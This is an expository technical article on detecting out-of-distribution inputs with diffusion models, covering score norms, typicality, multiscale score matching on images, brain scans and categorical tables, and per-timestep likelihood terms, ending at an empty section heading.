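# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with diffusion models: score norms, per-timestep likelihood terms and path curvature

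## What a diffusion model learns and how a novelty score is read from it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a set of familiar data. Inputs that do are inliers, and all others are outliers. In the unsupervised form of the task, the detector is built from a sample of unlabelled familiar data, called the inlier set, without any examples of outliers. OOD detection is needed wherever a system must act on inputs that its training did not cover. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical imaging and autonomous driving, where sensor noise, new acquisition settings or new content can push inputs away from the training data.

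A detector boils each input down to a single number, its novelty score, with higher values for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm above some threshold. (Several papers use the opposite sign, which changes nothing except the direction of the comparison.)

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. To do this, it learns, at every noise level, which way to move a noisy input to make it more probable. The detectors described below apply what the model has learned to images that it did not generate and that may not have been in its training data.

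### How researchers grade a detector

The standard experiment uses one image set as familiar data and another as unfamiliar data, and tests how well the novelty score separates held-out images of the first from images of the second. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that CIFAR-10 supplies the inliers. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher novelty score than a random inlier. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give inliers higher novelty scores than outliers.

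AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for comparing papers, but a detector in use must have one. A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), therefore measures performance at a single threshold. Inliers usually count as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of inliers pass. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. Some papers count outliers as the positives instead. Their FPR95 is the share of inliers that are flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers, and it is not comparable with the first.

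The same few image sets recur in nearly all the experiments.

| Image set | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size and style, in 100 other and mostly narrower classes |
| SVHN | Colour crops of house-number digits from Google Street View, 32 by 32 pixels |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces |
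| Textures | 5,640 photographs of surfaces and patterns, such as woven, cracked or dotted ones |
| MNIST | 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels |
| FashionMNIST | 70,000 greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags, in MNIST's format |

A person can easily tell CIFAR-10 images, such as frogs, from the house numbers in SVHN. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD task because the outliers have the same visual style as the inliers and differ only in what they depict.

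### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training begins by spoiling the data. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most of the detectors build. An image is a vector $x_0$ of $d$ pixel values between −1 and 1, with $d = 3072$ for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A chain of 1,000 steps then shrinks the image slightly each time and adds a little Gaussian noise, whose variance $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Since a sum of independent Gaussians is again Gaussian, nobody has to run the chain. One formula jumps straight to step $t$:

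$$x_t = \sigma_t\,\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 1 - \bar\alpha_t .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a vector of $d$ independent draws from the standard Gaussian, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $(1-\beta_s)$ over all steps $s$ up to $t$. It falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so $x_t$ slides from a clean image to pure noise. (Notation varies. In the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) the same symbol stands for the square root of this quantity.)

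The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and its task is to output the noise $\epsilon$. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

over images, noise draws and timesteps. No network can bring this to zero, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same $x_t$. Under squared error the best possible answer is the average over those combinations, $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]$. The network's output $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, its noise prediction, approximates that average.

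An average guess about noise turns out to carry exact information about probability. Write $p_t$ for the distribution of noised images at step $t$. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, a vector that points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. Tweedie's formula connects the score to denoising. It is simplest when the noise goes on without any shrinking, so that $x_t = x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$:

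$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = x_t + \sigma_t^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x_t).$$

The best denoised guess, $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x]$, equals the noisy input $x$ plus the noise variance $\sigma_t^2$ times the score. This follows because the density $p_t(x)$ is an average of Gaussians, one centred on each possible clean image $x_0$, and the gradient of each Gaussian at $x$ is its value there times $(x_0 - x)/\sigma_t^2$. Dividing the averaged gradient by $p_t(x)$ gives the score, which is therefore the average of $(x_0 - x)/\sigma_t^2$ with each $x_0$ weighted by how probable it is given $x$. That average is $(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x] - x)/\sigma_t^2$, and rearranging gives the formula.

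With the shrinking restored, the left-hand side becomes $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$. Comparing this with the noising formula gives the relation that the detectors use:

$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t] = -\,\sigma_t\, \nabla \log p_t(x_t).$$

The noise prediction and the score are thus the same vector up to sign and scale. The scale matters for length, because papers use "score norm" for the length of either one. For the ideal network, the squared length of the noise prediction averages at most $d$ on the training distribution at every noise level. The score is longer by a factor of $1/\sigma_t$, which is 100 at the first step of the schedule above.

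The score also describes different structure at different noise levels. At low noise, $p_t$ is close to the data distribution, and the score responds to fine local structure. At high noise, blurring removes individual peaks, and the score mostly points towards the global mass of the data (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*). This is why many detectors evaluate the network at several noise levels.

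Gaussian noise spreads $p_t$ over the whole space, so the true score exists at every point, including points near an outlier. But the network learned to approximate the score from noised training images. Far from those images it extrapolates, and no identity guarantees that its output is accurate there. This caveat applies to everything that follows.

### The path from an image to noise

The forward chain is random: the same image ends up somewhere else on each run. There is also a deterministic route that passes through exactly the same distributions $p_t$, the probability-flow equation,

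$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac12\, g(t)^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x).$$

The drift $f$ and the noise strength $g$ describe the forward process in continuous time. For the process of Ho and colleagues $f = -\tfrac12\beta_t x$ and $g^2 = \beta_t$, which gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\tfrac12\,\beta_t\,\bigl(x + \nabla \log p_t(x)\bigr).$$

Everything in the probability-flow equation except the score comes from the noise schedule. If the data were already standard Gaussian noise, the score would be $-x$, the right-hand side would be zero and no point would move. Real images each move along their own probability-flow path. The equation can be solved in either direction.

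Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, supplied the usual way of following this path with a trained network. Their method, DDIM, rescales the image to $\bar x_t = x_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and measures progress by the ratio of noise to signal, $\gamma_t = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. One step from $t$ to a noisier level $t'$ is then

$$\bar x_{t'} = \bar x_t + (\gamma_{t'} - \gamma_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

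This is Euler's method, the simplest method for solving a differential equation. It takes a short, straight step in the current direction, then recomputes the direction. Image generation runs these steps from noise to image. DDIM inversion runs them in reverse and produces one noise prediction per step, each requiring one network evaluation.

Ten-step inversions, which some detectors use, follow the true path only roughly. Song and colleagues encoded CIFAR-10 test images to noise and decoded them again. With ten steps each way, the mean squared error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014, a typical error of about 30 grey levels out of 255. With 1,000 steps each way, it was 0.0001.

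### The likelihood bound and why it fails

The most direct candidate for a novelty score is improbability. Training a diffusion model amounts to tightening a bound on the log likelihood of the data, and that bound is a sum over timesteps:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_0) \;\le\; L_T + \sum_{t=2}^{T} L_{t-1} + L_0 .$$

The term $L_T$ compares the fully noised image with pure noise and is negligible, and $L_0$ covers the last step back to whole pixel values. Each term in between compares the network's denoising step with the ideal step for someone who already knows $x_0$. Up to a constant it equals a weighted denoising error,

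$$L_{t-1} = w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + \text{const}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t}{2(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)} .$$

This weight belongs to one of the two variance settings that Ho and colleagues tried. The weights are largest at steps with little noise. Under their schedule, a unit of error at step 2 counts about 27 times as much as a unit at step 1,000. Dropping the weights, as their simplified training objective does, gave better-looking samples and a slightly worse bound. Several detectors use the per-timestep terms separately.

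The negative of the bound is an unreliable novelty score because a model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) tested this score using the CIFAR-10 model released alongside *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021). It reported an AUROC of 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, though published figures for this baseline conflict. This means that in about nine random pairs out of ten, a model trained on animals and vehicles assigned the house number a higher likelihood. This is probably partly because most of the code length goes into detail that people cannot see, as Ho and colleagues found for their models, so an image with little fine detail can have a short code whatever it depicts. Reversing the sign would not fix the problem. With a model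 trained on SVHN and SVHN as the familiar set, the same score reached 0.990 against CIFAR-10, which would fall to 0.010 if reversed. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it reached 0.521, which is close to chance with either sign.

### Typicality

In a high-dimensional Gaussian, an outlier can have a higher density than every inlier. The density of the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is highest at the origin and falls off as $e^{-r^2/2}$ with distance $r$. But the volume at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, and for large $d$ the product of the two peaks sharply near $r = \sqrt d$. With $d = 3072$, nearly all samples lie within a unit or two of 55.4 from the origin. The density at the origin is $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample, but in practice no sample will fall near the origin.

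*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample resembles it. Trained models behave similarly. A FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, yet never generated one. For diffusion models, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that targets high-density regions. Depending on the noise level, it produced cartoon-like drawings or blurry images, which ordinary samplers do not produce, even where the training data contained no such images.

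The region where samples do fall is the typical set. It consists of the inputs whose negative log density lies close to its average, the entropy $H$:

$$\bigl|\,-\log p(x) - H\,\bigr| \le \delta .$$

For the standard Gaussian this reduces to $\tfrac12\,\bigl|\,\lVert x\rVert^2 - d\,\bigr| \le \delta$, a thin shell of radius $\sqrt d$. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing whether an input is in this set instead of whether its density is high, so that inputs are flagged when their density is too high as well as when it is too low.

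Typicality is an attractive explanation of the failure, but it was disputed from the start. Choi and colleagues had already considered it and judged that it was not a crucial factor. It is also limited as a detector, because matching the typical density is necessary for an inlier but far from sufficient. For example, a vector with 55.4 in one coordinate and zero in the other 3,071 lies on the Gaussian shell and passes the test, although it looks nothing like a sample. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typicality is hard to extend beyond simple cases such as independent components, and concluded that nobody had yet made it work on single inputs from general distributions. Results collected by Heng and colleagues are consistent with these limits. A typicality test on Glow, a generative model from another family, scored 0.870 on CIFAR-10 against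 SVHN but only 0.548 against CIFAR-100.

### From a statistic to a decision

Most diffusion-based detectors use the practical part of the typicality idea by checking whether some statistic of the input has a usual value among inliers. They first run the diffusion model on every image in the inlier set and record the statistic, which may be one number or several. They then fit a simple model to the recorded values. The novelty score of a new image with statistic $s$ is either $-\log h(s)$, where $h$ is the fitted density, or the distance from $s$ to the nearest inlier values.

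When their statistic is a single number, Heng and colleagues, for instance, fit a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on each recorded value and adds the bumps up. For a six-number version they use a mixture of Gaussians. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) also uses a kernel density estimate, because the raw values of its statistic were not comparable across datasets, noise levels and models. A threshold can be set using inliers alone. If it is the 95th percentile of held-out inliers' novelty scores, and anything above it is flagged, about 5% of inliers will trigger a false alarm. The inliers should be held out because a model may treat images it trained on differently from new ones. For the same reason, Nalisnick and colleagues calibrated their test on a validation set kept out of training.

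The recipe also uses the diffusion model to produce the measurements and a second-stage model to define what is familiar, whereas likelihood methods use one model for both. The diffusion model's training data, called the base dataset, need not be the inlier set.

A one-sided rule, which flags an input only when its statistic is high or only when it is low, needs a reason to expect outliers on that side. Shoushtari and colleagues give a reason for their statistic, which measures the denoiser's uncertainty. On average, a denoiser fitted to the inliers makes larger errors on outliers than one fitted to those outliers would. They therefore standardise the values against the training images, add them up and treat high totals as novel. No such argument is available for the length of the score. Heng and colleagues' theory predicts that this length will differ between inliers and outliers, but not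 which will have the larger value, and Shoushtari and colleagues report that the order changes from one task to another. The Gaussian shows why it can. Its score at $x$ is $-x$, so the length is about $\sqrt d$ on the shell, greater outside it, and zero at the origin, where the density is highest.

A fitted density gives a high novelty score to any value that is rare among inliers, so it works as a two-sided rule that can flag outliers both above and below the inliers. This protects against guessing the direction wrong, but it makes the rule somewhat less sensitive than a one-sided rule that guesses right. Suppose all the outliers fall above the inliers and the false-alarm rate is set at 5%. A one-sided rule can put its cutoff at the 95th percentile of inlier values. A two-sided rule that reserves half of its false alarms for the lower tail must put its upper cutoff at the 97.5th percentile,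 so it misses the outliers between those two percentiles.

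## The size of the score at one noise level and at many

The length of the score is the simplest statistic to read from a diffusion model, and the case for it rests on one line of calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value, so

$$\lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert = \frac{\lVert \nabla p(x) \rVert}{p(x)} .$$

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so a small density makes the score long unless the gradient is even smaller. For a one-dimensional Gaussian of variance $v$, the score at distance $r$ from the centre has length $r/v$, which grows steadily as points become less probable. This suggests a one-sided rule that flags images with long scores.

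The rule fails where the density is low but flat. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however low, so an outlier near a small local peak gets a short score, just like an inlier near the main one. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) raised this objection in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and tested the rule on images. They trained a network on FashionMNIST and measured the length of its score at the smallest noise level. CIFAR-10 photographs got long scores, as the rule predicts, but MNIST digits got scores about as long as those of FashionMNIST images.

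Earlier work with a related quantity had also given mixed results. Grathwohl and colleagues reinterpreted a classifier as a density model and used the length of the gradient of its log density to detect unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.67, for the log density itself, to 0.83, which was still not enough for a good detector.

### A false peak that only heavy noise exposes

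Mahmood and colleagues explain the failure with a one-dimensional toy distribution. Inliers cluster around 10, a thin region around 30 has very little probability, and there is a small false peak around 50. Points near 30 and 50 both count as outliers. Adding Gaussian noise to the data smooths this density, and more noise widens the neighbourhood that determines the slope at each point.

For example, suppose 99% of the probability is in a Gaussian centred on 10 and 1% is in a Gaussian centred on 50, each with standard deviation 2. Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ raises both variances from 4 to $4+\sigma^2$. At the point 50, the score points towards 10, and its length is $40/(4+\sigma^2)$ times the probability that a noised point at 50 started in the cluster around 10. That probability is practically zero at $\sigma = 0.1$, 4% at $\sigma = 10$ and 93% at $\sigma = 20$.

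| Noise scale $\sigma$ | Length of the score at the false peak (50) | Length of the score at an ordinary inlier (12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

At the smallest scale the outlier looks more familiar than the inlier, and at the middle scale the two are hard to tell apart. The main cluster outweighs the false peak only at the largest scale, where the outlier's score is about 19 times as long as the inlier's.

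However, a noise scale large enough to separate distant outliers from inliers can fail to separate some of the closer ones. In the original toy distribution, a scale of 0.1 already gives the points near 30 long scores, because it tilts the density there towards the inliers. At a scale of 20, the scores at these points overlap in length with those of inliers. Mahmood and colleagues therefore concluded that a detector needs a range of scales.

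A trained network adds a second reason, which the toy distribution leaves out because its scores are exact. With little noise, the training points stay close to the data, so the network isn't trained in the empty regions where outliers lie. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained on two small Gaussian clusters in the plane. At low noise, the learned score was informative only near the clusters. At high noise, it still pointed in the right direction, but its length differed less between familiar and unfamiliar points. An intermediate level worked best. *MULDE* (2024), a detector for video, describes the same compromise and notes that finding the best level by experiment requires examples of outliers, which are rarely available. It also uses many levels, but fits its second-stage model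 to estimates of the log density at each level instead of score lengths.

### Noise levels as frequency bands

A Gaussian example shows what several noise levels measure together. Suppose that the inliers are Gaussian with mean zero and vary independently along two directions. In an image, the coarse direction might be a broad gradient from light to dark, with variance 100, and the fine direction a pixel-level texture, with variance 0.01. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ turns a variance $v$ into $v+\sigma^2$, so the score along that direction is $-x/(v+\sigma^2)$. For an inlier, $x^2$ averages $v$, and the expected squared score along the direction is

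$$\frac{v}{(v+\sigma^2)^2}.$$

At noise variance 0.01, this expression is 25 for the fine direction and 0.01 for the coarse one, so the fine direction's value is about 2500 times larger. At noise variance 100, the values are 0.000001 and 0.0025, so the coarse direction's value is larger by the same factor. At any noise level, the expression is largest when $v = \sigma^2$, so each level responds most to directions whose variance matches that of the noise.

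In photographs, coarse patterns generally vary much more than fine ones. A list of score lengths, from high noise to low, is therefore roughly like a list of the energies in a sound's frequency bands, from bass to treble. The comparison is exact only for Gaussian data, because for real images the directions of variation and their variances change from one part of image space to another.

The same example shows why a short score can be a warning sign. With 1,000 fine directions, each with variance 0.01, and noise variance 0.01, the squared length of an inlier's score averages about 25,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,100. An image that is too smooth, with a variance of only 0.001 in its fine directions, has a score with a squared length of about 2,500, some 20 standard deviations below that average. A rule that flags unusual lengths on either side would easily detect this image, but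 a rule that flags only long scores would rank it as more familiar than virtually every inlier. Something similar probably happens with CIFAR-10 against SVHN, since many of SVHN's house-number crops have less fine detail than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles.

A length also combines all the directions into one number, so an excess of energy in one direction can offset a shortage in another at the same noise level. One remedy is to keep the whole noise prediction and compare it with its usual distribution. *FirstDiff* (2026), a detector for multivariate time series, measured how far the predicted noise lies from its distribution on normal data. Plain Euclidean distance gave an average F1 score of 92.07%, where F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each component usually varies and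 how the components vary together, gave 92.94%. The gain was small in that setting, though images have far more components.

### The multiscale method step by step

Mahmood and colleagues turned the idea into a detector called Multiscale Score Matching Analysis (MSMA). It uses a noise-conditioned score network, an early relative of today's diffusion models. This kind of network adds noise to an image without scaling down its pixel values. The method has four steps.

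1. Choose ten noise levels in a geometric sequence from 1 down to 0.01, each about 60% of the one before. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the highest level swamps the image and the lowest is invisible to the eye.
2. Train one network on the inlier set to estimate the score at all ten levels. The network receives a noised image together with a label for the noise level.
3. Run the trained network on every training image at each of the ten levels and record the length of each output. Each image is now a list of ten numbers.
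4. Fit a second-stage model to these lists. The novelty score of a new image depends on how unusual its own list is under that model.

Mahmood and colleagues multiply each score by its noise level so that the large scores at low noise do not dominate the list. The length of the scaled score is the length of the noise prediction. Their official code, ahsanMah's *Multiscale Score Matching Analysis*, uses weighted norms.

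They tried three second-stage models. The first is a Gaussian mixture with between 2 and 20 components, with the number chosen by cross-validation on inliers. The second is a normalizing flow, a network that transforms the lists reversibly into Gaussian noise and so assigns each one a density. The third stores the inliers' lists in a KD tree, a data structure for fast neighbour searches, and measures how far a new list is from its nearest neighbours. All three are two-sided rules, so they can flag score norms that are unusually small as well as unusually large.

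The second-stage models were trained on the same images as the network, so setting a threshold would require held-out inliers. This does not affect the published AUROC values, which were computed on test images.

### What goes into the network

The phrase "score norm at noise level $\sigma$" does not specify where the network evaluates the score. Detectors in this literature evaluate it at different points, sometimes under the same name.

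- **Clean image.** The formulas of Mahmood and colleagues put in the image itself, without added noise, and change only the noise-level label.
- **Point on the path.** Heng and colleagues, who sum the norms along the probability-flow path, put in the point that DDIM inversion has reached at each step. This point contains no random noise.
- **Randomly noised image.** Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, describe their version of MSMA as a faithful port. Yet it adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image before each evaluation and records the length of the noise prediction.

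In the Gaussian example, adding random noise to an input contributes $\sigma^2$ to its energy along every direction, whether the image is an inlier or not. The probability-flow path adds no noise, and the inlier model's path stretches each coordinate by $\sqrt{(v+\sigma^2)/v}$, a factor that doesn't depend on the image. The table gives the expected squared score along one fine direction at noise variance 0.01, for an inlier with variance 0.01 and a smooth outlier with variance 0.001.

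| Input to the network | Inlier | Smooth outlier | Outlier divided by inlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 25 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Point on the path | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Randomly noised image | 50 | 27.5 | 0.55 |

With clean images and path points, the outlier has a tenth of the inlier's energy at every noise level. With random noise, this difference shrinks as the noise grows, and at noise variance 1 the outlier has 99% of the inlier's energy along this direction. Random noise also changes how much each frequency band contributes. The expected squared score of an inlier becomes $1/(v+\sigma^2)$, which no longer peaks where the variance $v$ equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Even at noise variance 100, the fine direction contributes twice as much as the coarse one, and nearly all of its contribution comes from the added noise.

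These figures assume an exact score, which the network may not give for clean images. In training, it receives images with noise that matches the label. At $\sigma = 1$, a noised colour image of 32 by 32 pixels lies about 55 units from its original, so a clean image with that label is unlike anything in training, and the network has to extrapolate for inliers and outliers alike. Detection can still work, because the second-stage model learns from inlier outputs that come from the same extrapolation, but the norms may differ from the true score lengths that the toy examples describe. Adding random noise keeps inliers within the conditions of training but makes the signal weaker and noisier. Results for "MSMA" with different inputs therefore come from different detectors, and the choice of input is one possible reason why the method does worse in some later reruns.

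### Results on images and brain scans

The table gives the AUROC that Mahmood and colleagues report for each second-stage model. They used the same ten noise levels in every task.

| Inliers against outliers | Gaussian mixture | Normalizing flow | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.693 |
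| Brain scans, ages 9–11 against age 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 against age 2 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 against age 4 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.957 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 against age 6 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The first two rows matter most because likelihood scores do very well on this pair of datasets in one direction but fail in the other, whereas MSMA works in both. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, MSMA's FPR95 is 11.4% with the Gaussian mixture and 4.1% with nearest neighbours. The best earlier unsupervised result that Mahmood and colleagues cite is an AUROC of 0.930, from likelihood ratios. That method divides an image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model that captures only background statistics.

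The method did less well on greyscale images. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the Gaussian mixture scores 0.826, far above the plain likelihood's 0.089 but far below the 0.994 published for likelihood ratios with tuned settings. Mahmood and colleagues could not reproduce that last number with the released code. The ranking of the second-stage models also changes, with nearest neighbours the best of the three for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but the worst here, by 13 points. A user without outliers to test on could not know which model to pick, so the best entry in each row overstates the performance they can rely on.

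Mahmood and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 and SVHN against resized or cropped photographs of objects and scenes from three other collections. AUROC was 0.999 or higher in every case, so close to perfect that traces of the image processing may explain part of the result.

Mahmood and colleagues wanted a detector that could find atypical brain development, and their test on brain scans comes closer to that purpose. The inliers were about 11,000 image slices from magnetic resonance scans of 3,500 children aged 9 to 11. The outliers were scans of children aged 1, 2, 4 and 6, with 500 scans for each age. A child's brain grows and its image contrast changes with age, so the task gets steadily harder as the outliers get closer in age to the inliers. With the Gaussian mixture, 0.2% of the one-year-olds passed as familiar at the 95% threshold, rising to 0.6% at age 2, 23.7% at age 4 and 30.5% at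 age 6.

For comparison, an ordinary classifier trained to separate the inliers from the one-year-olds did so perfectly, but it generalized poorly to other ages, reaching only 0.648 for two-year-olds and 0.815 for six-year-olds. A detector based on a generative adversarial network, another kind of image generator, reached between 0.724 and 0.906. The inliers and outliers came from different studies, so differences in scanners or procedures may have raised all these figures. Such differences alone would not explain why MSMA's performance falls steadily as the children get older, but they could account for some of the 0.950 at age 6.

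### Whether it takes ten levels

Mahmood and colleagues varied the number and range of noise levels, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and the pooled resized and cropped photographs as the outliers. They tried 1, 3, 10, 15 and 20 levels, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 1. Three levels were too few, and going beyond ten made little difference. They then kept ten levels and set the highest to 0.5, 1, 2 or 10. The default of 1 was best, and higher values lowered performance. This is consistent with the range of pixel values, since noise of standard deviation 1 already hides nearly everything in an image.

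These tests support the defaults, but the full method is nearly perfect on those outliers, so the experiment had little room to show differences among good settings. The single-level version used only the highest noise level, $\sigma = 1$, where the score responds mainly to coarse structure. Its failure shows that one high noise level is not enough, but a lower one might have come closer to the full method.

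Livernoche and colleagues tested that possibility on tables of numbers instead of images. They used the 57 datasets in the ADBench benchmark and trained only on normal samples. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what fraction of a detector's alarms are correct as it catches more anomalies. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common anomalies are. A network with a single noise level and a one-sided rule on the length of its output averaged 0.584, while the multiscale method averaged 0.550 with the same architecture. They therefore attribute much of the earlier advantage of multiscale methods to weak architectures in the comparisons.

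The result is strong evidence that many noise levels are not always necessary, but the single-level detector's performance varied a lot with the chosen level and fell sharply at both extremes. Setting a separate noise level for each column of the table, based on the shape of that column's distribution, made the detector less sensitive to the choice of level and raised the average to 0.627. It is unclear how far the finding applies to images, because most tables have far fewer columns than an image has pixels, and tables have no equivalent of the over-smooth photograph whose score is too small. On image features from a separate pretrained network, the column-by-column method was competitive but not the best.

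The same experiments show that score norms, whether taken at one noise level or many, need training data that is nearly free of outliers. Training pulls the learned score towards zero at the training points, so any anomalies among them get short scores and look normal. The single-level detector matched a simple nearest-neighbour method on clean training data, but fell behind, at 0.194 against 0.239, when the training data included anomalies. Livernoche and colleagues recovered much of the loss by leaving out, at each training step, the fifth of the samples with the longest scores, as judged by a slowly updated copy of the network. This raised the detector's average to 0.321. The same change did not help the multiscale method, which went from 0.177 to 0.169.

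### Norms for parts of an image

A norm over a whole image cannot show which part is unusual, and a small abnormality may hardly change the total. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2024), in *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis*, therefore compute the norms separately for each patch of a three-dimensional brain scan. What is normal in one patch depends on the rest of the image. In their example, a brown right eye is typical of faces in general but not next to a black left eye. Fitting an independent second-stage model at every patch position would be simplest, but it would ignore this dependence.

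Spatial-MSMA uses a single normalizing flow for all patches. For each patch, the flow estimates the probability of its score norms at several noise levels, given the patch's position and a summary of the whole scan from a second network. The negative log probabilities form a map of the scan, with high values in unusual places.

The experiment used 1,650 scans of typically developing children, with 1,320 for training and 165 for testing. A simulator added artificial lesions to the test scans. Spatial-MSMA, which computes the norms patch by patch, found 83% of the lesions, and 96% of the regions it marked overlapped a lesion. The next most sensitive method, which uses a diffusion model to generate a healthy version of the scan and compares the two, found 68%, but only 17% of its marked regions overlapped a lesion. A conventional attribution technique, which traced the whole-image MSMA score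 back to individual locations, found 43%, and 16% of its marked regions overlapped a lesion.

These numbers are probably higher than a hospital would see. For each test scan, Mahmood and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched the true lesion outline, which is unknown in practice. They did this for every method, so the ranking is still fair. A lesion also counted as found if a marked region touched any part of it, and the simulated lesions were brightened by 50% after they were generated. Spatial-MSMA tended to mark areas somewhat larger than the lesions.

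### Norms for categories

A score norm is the size of a gradient, which can't be computed directly for categorical data such as occupation or network protocol because their values can't change by small amounts. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2023) therefore replaces each category with a list of probabilities, one for each possible value. A definite category has probability 1 for its own value and 0 for the others, except for a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite.

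The noise then consists of two operations. The first adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability. The second divides the results by a temperature $\lambda$ and rescales them so that they are again the logarithms of probabilities that sum to 1. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to one category. At a high temperature, the probabilities become almost equal, and the original category is hard to recognise. The temperature thus plays the part of the noise level. If $x$ is the original list for a feature with $K$ possible values, and $\tilde x$ is the noised list of log probabilities, the score that the network learns to match has the components

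$$-\lambda + \lambda K\,\operatorname{softmax}(\log x - \lambda \tilde x)_i ,$$

where softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Everything in this expression except $x$ is known at the noised point, so the task is again a form of denoising. The rest of the method is the same as MSMA. The network's output at 20 temperatures between 2 and 20 gives 20 norms, and a Gaussian mixture learns their usual values.

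The method had the highest average precision (a close relative of the area under the precision-recall curve) on four of seven tables of mostly categorical data. It reached 82.4% on a set of network intrusions, against 71.2% for the next best method, and 47.8% on census records, against 41.2%. Its lead was two points on the third table and well within the variation between runs on the fourth. On a solar flare dataset, a simple statistical method that looks for extreme values in each column beat it, 72.2% to 63.3%. On a chess dataset where anomalies made up about 1% of the test samples, no method exceeded 2.4%.

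A second experiment used the method to find bad segmentations, in which a model has assigned the wrong object class to parts of an image. Mahmood and colleagues trained the score network on photographs paired with correct segmentation masks, which are categorical data with one class for each pixel. They then ranked a pretrained segmentation model's output for 1,449 photographs by how unusual it was. Among the 50 outputs ranked most unusual, higher novelty scores went with larger segmentation errors. Many of these masks were missing most of the object or labelled nearly everything as background. Another detector, which encloses normal data in the smallest possible sphere, mostly picked reasonable masks as the most unusual. The score network took a million training steps, or up to a day, while the simple methods for tables take seconds.

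## Separate timesteps of the likelihood bound

MSMA keeps a separate score norm for each noise level, and a detector can take the likelihood bound apart in the same way. Without its two end terms and a constant, the bound is

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_t\,e_t(x_0), \qquad e_t(x_0)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $e_t(x_0)$ is the average squared error of the noise prediction when the network receives the image $x_0$ with fresh noise at step $t$. An unfamiliar image can be easy to denoise at some steps and hard at others. The sum hides this, and its weights favour the steps with little noise, where the error depends most on how simple the image is.

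### What each step measures

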